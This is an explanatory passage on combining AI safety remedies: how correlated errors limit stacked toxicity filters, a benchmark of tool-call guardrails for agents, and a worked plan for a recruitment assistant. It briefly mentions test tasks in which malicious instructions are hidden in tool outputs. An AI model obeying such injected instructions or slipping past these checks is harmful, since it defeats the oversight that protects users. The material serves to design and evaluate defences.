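
Companies often respond to an unreliable check by adding another. If two filters each miss 10% of toxic messages and their errors are independent, both will miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same messages, the second filter adds nothing and 10% still get through. Most pairs fall between these extremes:

share missed by both = m² + c × m(1 − m),

where m is the share that each filter misses and c is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10% and c at 0.5, both filters miss 5.5%.

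A second output filter can catch more toxic replies, but it also blocks more acceptable ones. If 1,000 of a million replies are toxic, a filter that misses 10% of toxic replies and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable ones will let through 100 toxic replies and block 9,990 acceptable ones. If a second filter has the same error rates, the two filters' errors are independent, and either filter can block a reply, only 10 toxic replies get through, but the number of acceptable replies blocked rises to about 19,900. If the filters instead miss the same toxic replies but make independent mistakes on acceptable ones, the second filter still blocks about 9,900 more acceptable replies and catches no additional toxic ones.

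Filters trained on similar labels are likely to make the same mistakes. Chance and Chang's systems, for example, all did worst on the same reclaimed slur. But two filters for the same job can have different weaknesses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three filters on the same answers. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 16.2% for WildGuard, but it flagged more answers about chemical weapons than either of the others. Agreement between pairs of filters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. These scores don't measure how many harmful answers both filters missed, because they also count the cases where both were right.

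A company can measure how much two filters' misses overlap by running both on messages that people have already labelled. In a hypothetical test, each filter misses 20 of 200 toxic messages, and 12 of those messages are the same for both. The second filter therefore catches only eight of the 20 messages that the first misses, and the two together miss 12, or 6%.

Remedies of different kinds should share fewer errors than remedies of the same kind, because they depend on different information or act at different points. For instance, an unusual insult may get past a filter, but it can't appear in a reply that the company wrote in advance. A recruiter's check adds less if the recruiter sees the filter's result first, because people tend to follow a machine's suggestion.

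*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports an early test of combining strict removal of toxic training text with an output filter. With both in place, 8% of toxic openings still led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. That is lower than the roughly 15% expected if the filter had reduced the cases left after the removal by the same proportion as it did alone. However, this measure differs from the share of individual messages missed.

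Nawal and colleagues combined an output filter with a change to the product. They had the system fetch the web page first, in response to a harmless instruction, and only then gave the model the harmful request. With the filter alone, 5.1% of answers were harmful after retrieval, compared with 3.6% without retrieval. Changing the order as well reduced this gap from 1.5 percentage points to 0.7. But the filter had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%, which would be too high for most products. Neither experiment compared its combination with a pair of similar filters, so the evidence that different remedies combine better than similar ones is indirect.

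### System prompts and guardrails for agents

An agent is a model that can act through tools such as a calendar or a customer database. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preventing agents' mistakes. One added safety instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The other checked each tool call for missing information, skipped steps and unnecessary actions before it ran. If the check found a problem, the agent could revise its plan up to twice before the system blocked the action and alerted a person.

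One study tested six models on 580 tasks, such as arranging meetings and looking up orders. Nearly a third of the tasks included a complication, such as incomplete data or a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The tool checks raised every model's score, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. The instructions given to the models helped DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.5 points but had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 (+0.4), Gemini 3 Pro (+0.3) or GPT-5.2 Pro (−0.3).

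In a more detailed test of Claude Opus 4.5, the checks corrected 30 of the agent's 151 failures and turned only two of its 429 successes into failures. The other 121 failures remained, so the checks were a useful second layer but a poor substitute for a more reliable agent.

The result is consistent with the idea that a check at a different point adds more than another instruction to the same model, but it isn't a clean test because the checks also gave agents a chance to try again, which the instructions did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the tasks, ran the checks and judged the results, so the checks may have favoured the judge's idea of a correct answer. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform. The study also compared the two defences only as alternatives, and it measured mistakes in using tools, not abusive or biased text.

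### Remedies for the recruitment assistant

The four diagnostic questions lead to a different first remedy for each of the assistant's harms. The workloads, test sizes and limits in this plan are invented, and a real company would set them based on how much harm an error could do.

The assistant gave a false answer about visas without using the visa policy, which contains the right one. The first remedy is to retrieve the policy, show the relevant sentence next to each answer and send the question to a recruiter when the documents don't cover it. The company tests this with 300 questions that its documents can answer and 300 that they can't, aiming for no more than six wrong answers in the first set and no invented answers in the second. Even a perfect result on the second set leaves some doubt, because an assistant that invents an answer 1% of the time would pass all 300 questions about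 one time in 20.

Retrieval may make the assistant more willing to help with harmful requests, such as the manager's question about older applicants. The company should test for this by asking a set of such questions with retrieval on and off. If the assistant invents more than three answers in the second set, or gives an applicant a wrong answer about visas after launch, the company stops it from answering visa questions and links to the policy instead.

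For abusive messages, the first remedy is an output filter, because an insult is usually visible in a single message and the company can't retrain the model. If the assistant writes 10,000 messages a month and 10 are toxic, a filter that catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will let about one toxic message through and block about 100 acceptable ones. Recruiters can read the 109 blocked messages in about two hours if each takes a minute.

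A random sample of 1,000 sent messages would usually contain no toxic ones, so reading such a sample is a poor way to measure success. The company can instead give the filter 200 abusive drafts and count how many it passes, and it can let applicants report messages. It should also watch for delays to applicants who mention abuse in a previous job, because a reply that quotes their words may trigger the filter. If the filter passes more than 20 of the 200 drafts, or three applicants receive abuse in a month, a recruiter should approve every message. The company can also answer common questions, such as "When will I hear back?", with replies a person wrote in advance, which would probably help more than a second filter.

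Skew in generated pictures appears only across a set, and the company has to choose a target before it can correct it. If it wants equal numbers of men and women in its adverts, the first remedy is to ask the generator for twenty pictures of female managers and twenty of male ones. Counting them afterwards shows little beyond whether the generator followed the prompts. A better measure of success is to show people pictures that include both men and women and ask who seems to be in charge.

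Changing the prompts could introduce false variety, for example in a picture of the people who founded the company in 1994. If viewers still choose the man in more than 60% of the mixed pictures after two rounds of prompt changes, the company stops generating them and photographs its own staff.

An AI system ranks job applicants, and older applicants reach the shortlist half as often as equally qualified younger ones. The past ratings behind the ranking may reflect prejudice. Since the harm is serious and a repair will take time, the first remedy is to withdraw the ranking immediately. Recruiters then judge CVs against written criteria without seeing the old ranks, which could influence them.

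The company can test a new version privately, using paired CVs that differ only in their dates and real applications that recruiters have already assessed. It brings the ranking back only if the shortlisting rates for equally qualified older and younger applicants differ by less than five percentage points. A test with about 120 applicants in each age group would have an 80% chance of detecting the present gap between 30% and 15%, but a gap between 30% and 25% would require about 1,250 in each group. Withdrawing the ranking slows decisions and leaves applicants exposed to any prejudice among the recruiters, so the company should measure the recruiters' shortlists in the same way. If no version passes within a year, the company abandons the ranking.

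### What the remedies cost

The next table compares the practical drawbacks of the remedies. The deployment times are rough estimates for a company like this one, and the filter delays come from published tests of different products.

| Remedy | Time to deploy | Delay per answer | Access needed | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Days, including tests of the threshold | Often under 0.1 seconds, but about 10 seconds for one that writes out its reasoning | The messages | Switch it off |
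| Retrieval grounding | Days to weeks, mostly to put the documents in order | A search and a longer prompt | The documents and the prompt | Disconnect the search |
| Fine-tuning | Weeks, mostly to prepare examples and test the result | Usually none | The weights, or a supplier's fine-tuning service | Restore the earlier version |
| New pretraining data | Months | None | The full training data and a great deal of computing power | Return to an older model |
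| Withdrawal of a function | Hours | None, though a person may then have to do the task | The product's settings | Switch the function back on |
| Review by a person | Days to weeks, to train reviewers | Minutes to days | The output and enough information to judge it | Stop the reviews |

Delays from checks add up when an agent takes several steps. Naik and colleagues ran three checks at the same time before each step, so an agent that revised its plan twice had to wait for them again each time. The wait may be acceptable for booking an interview but annoying in a chat about leave.

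A remedy that is easy to reverse is easier to test, because the company can switch it off for some users and compare the results. Fine-tuning is harder to undo if a supplier hosts the model and retires the earlier version. Before fine-tuning, the company should find out how long the supplier will keep that version available.
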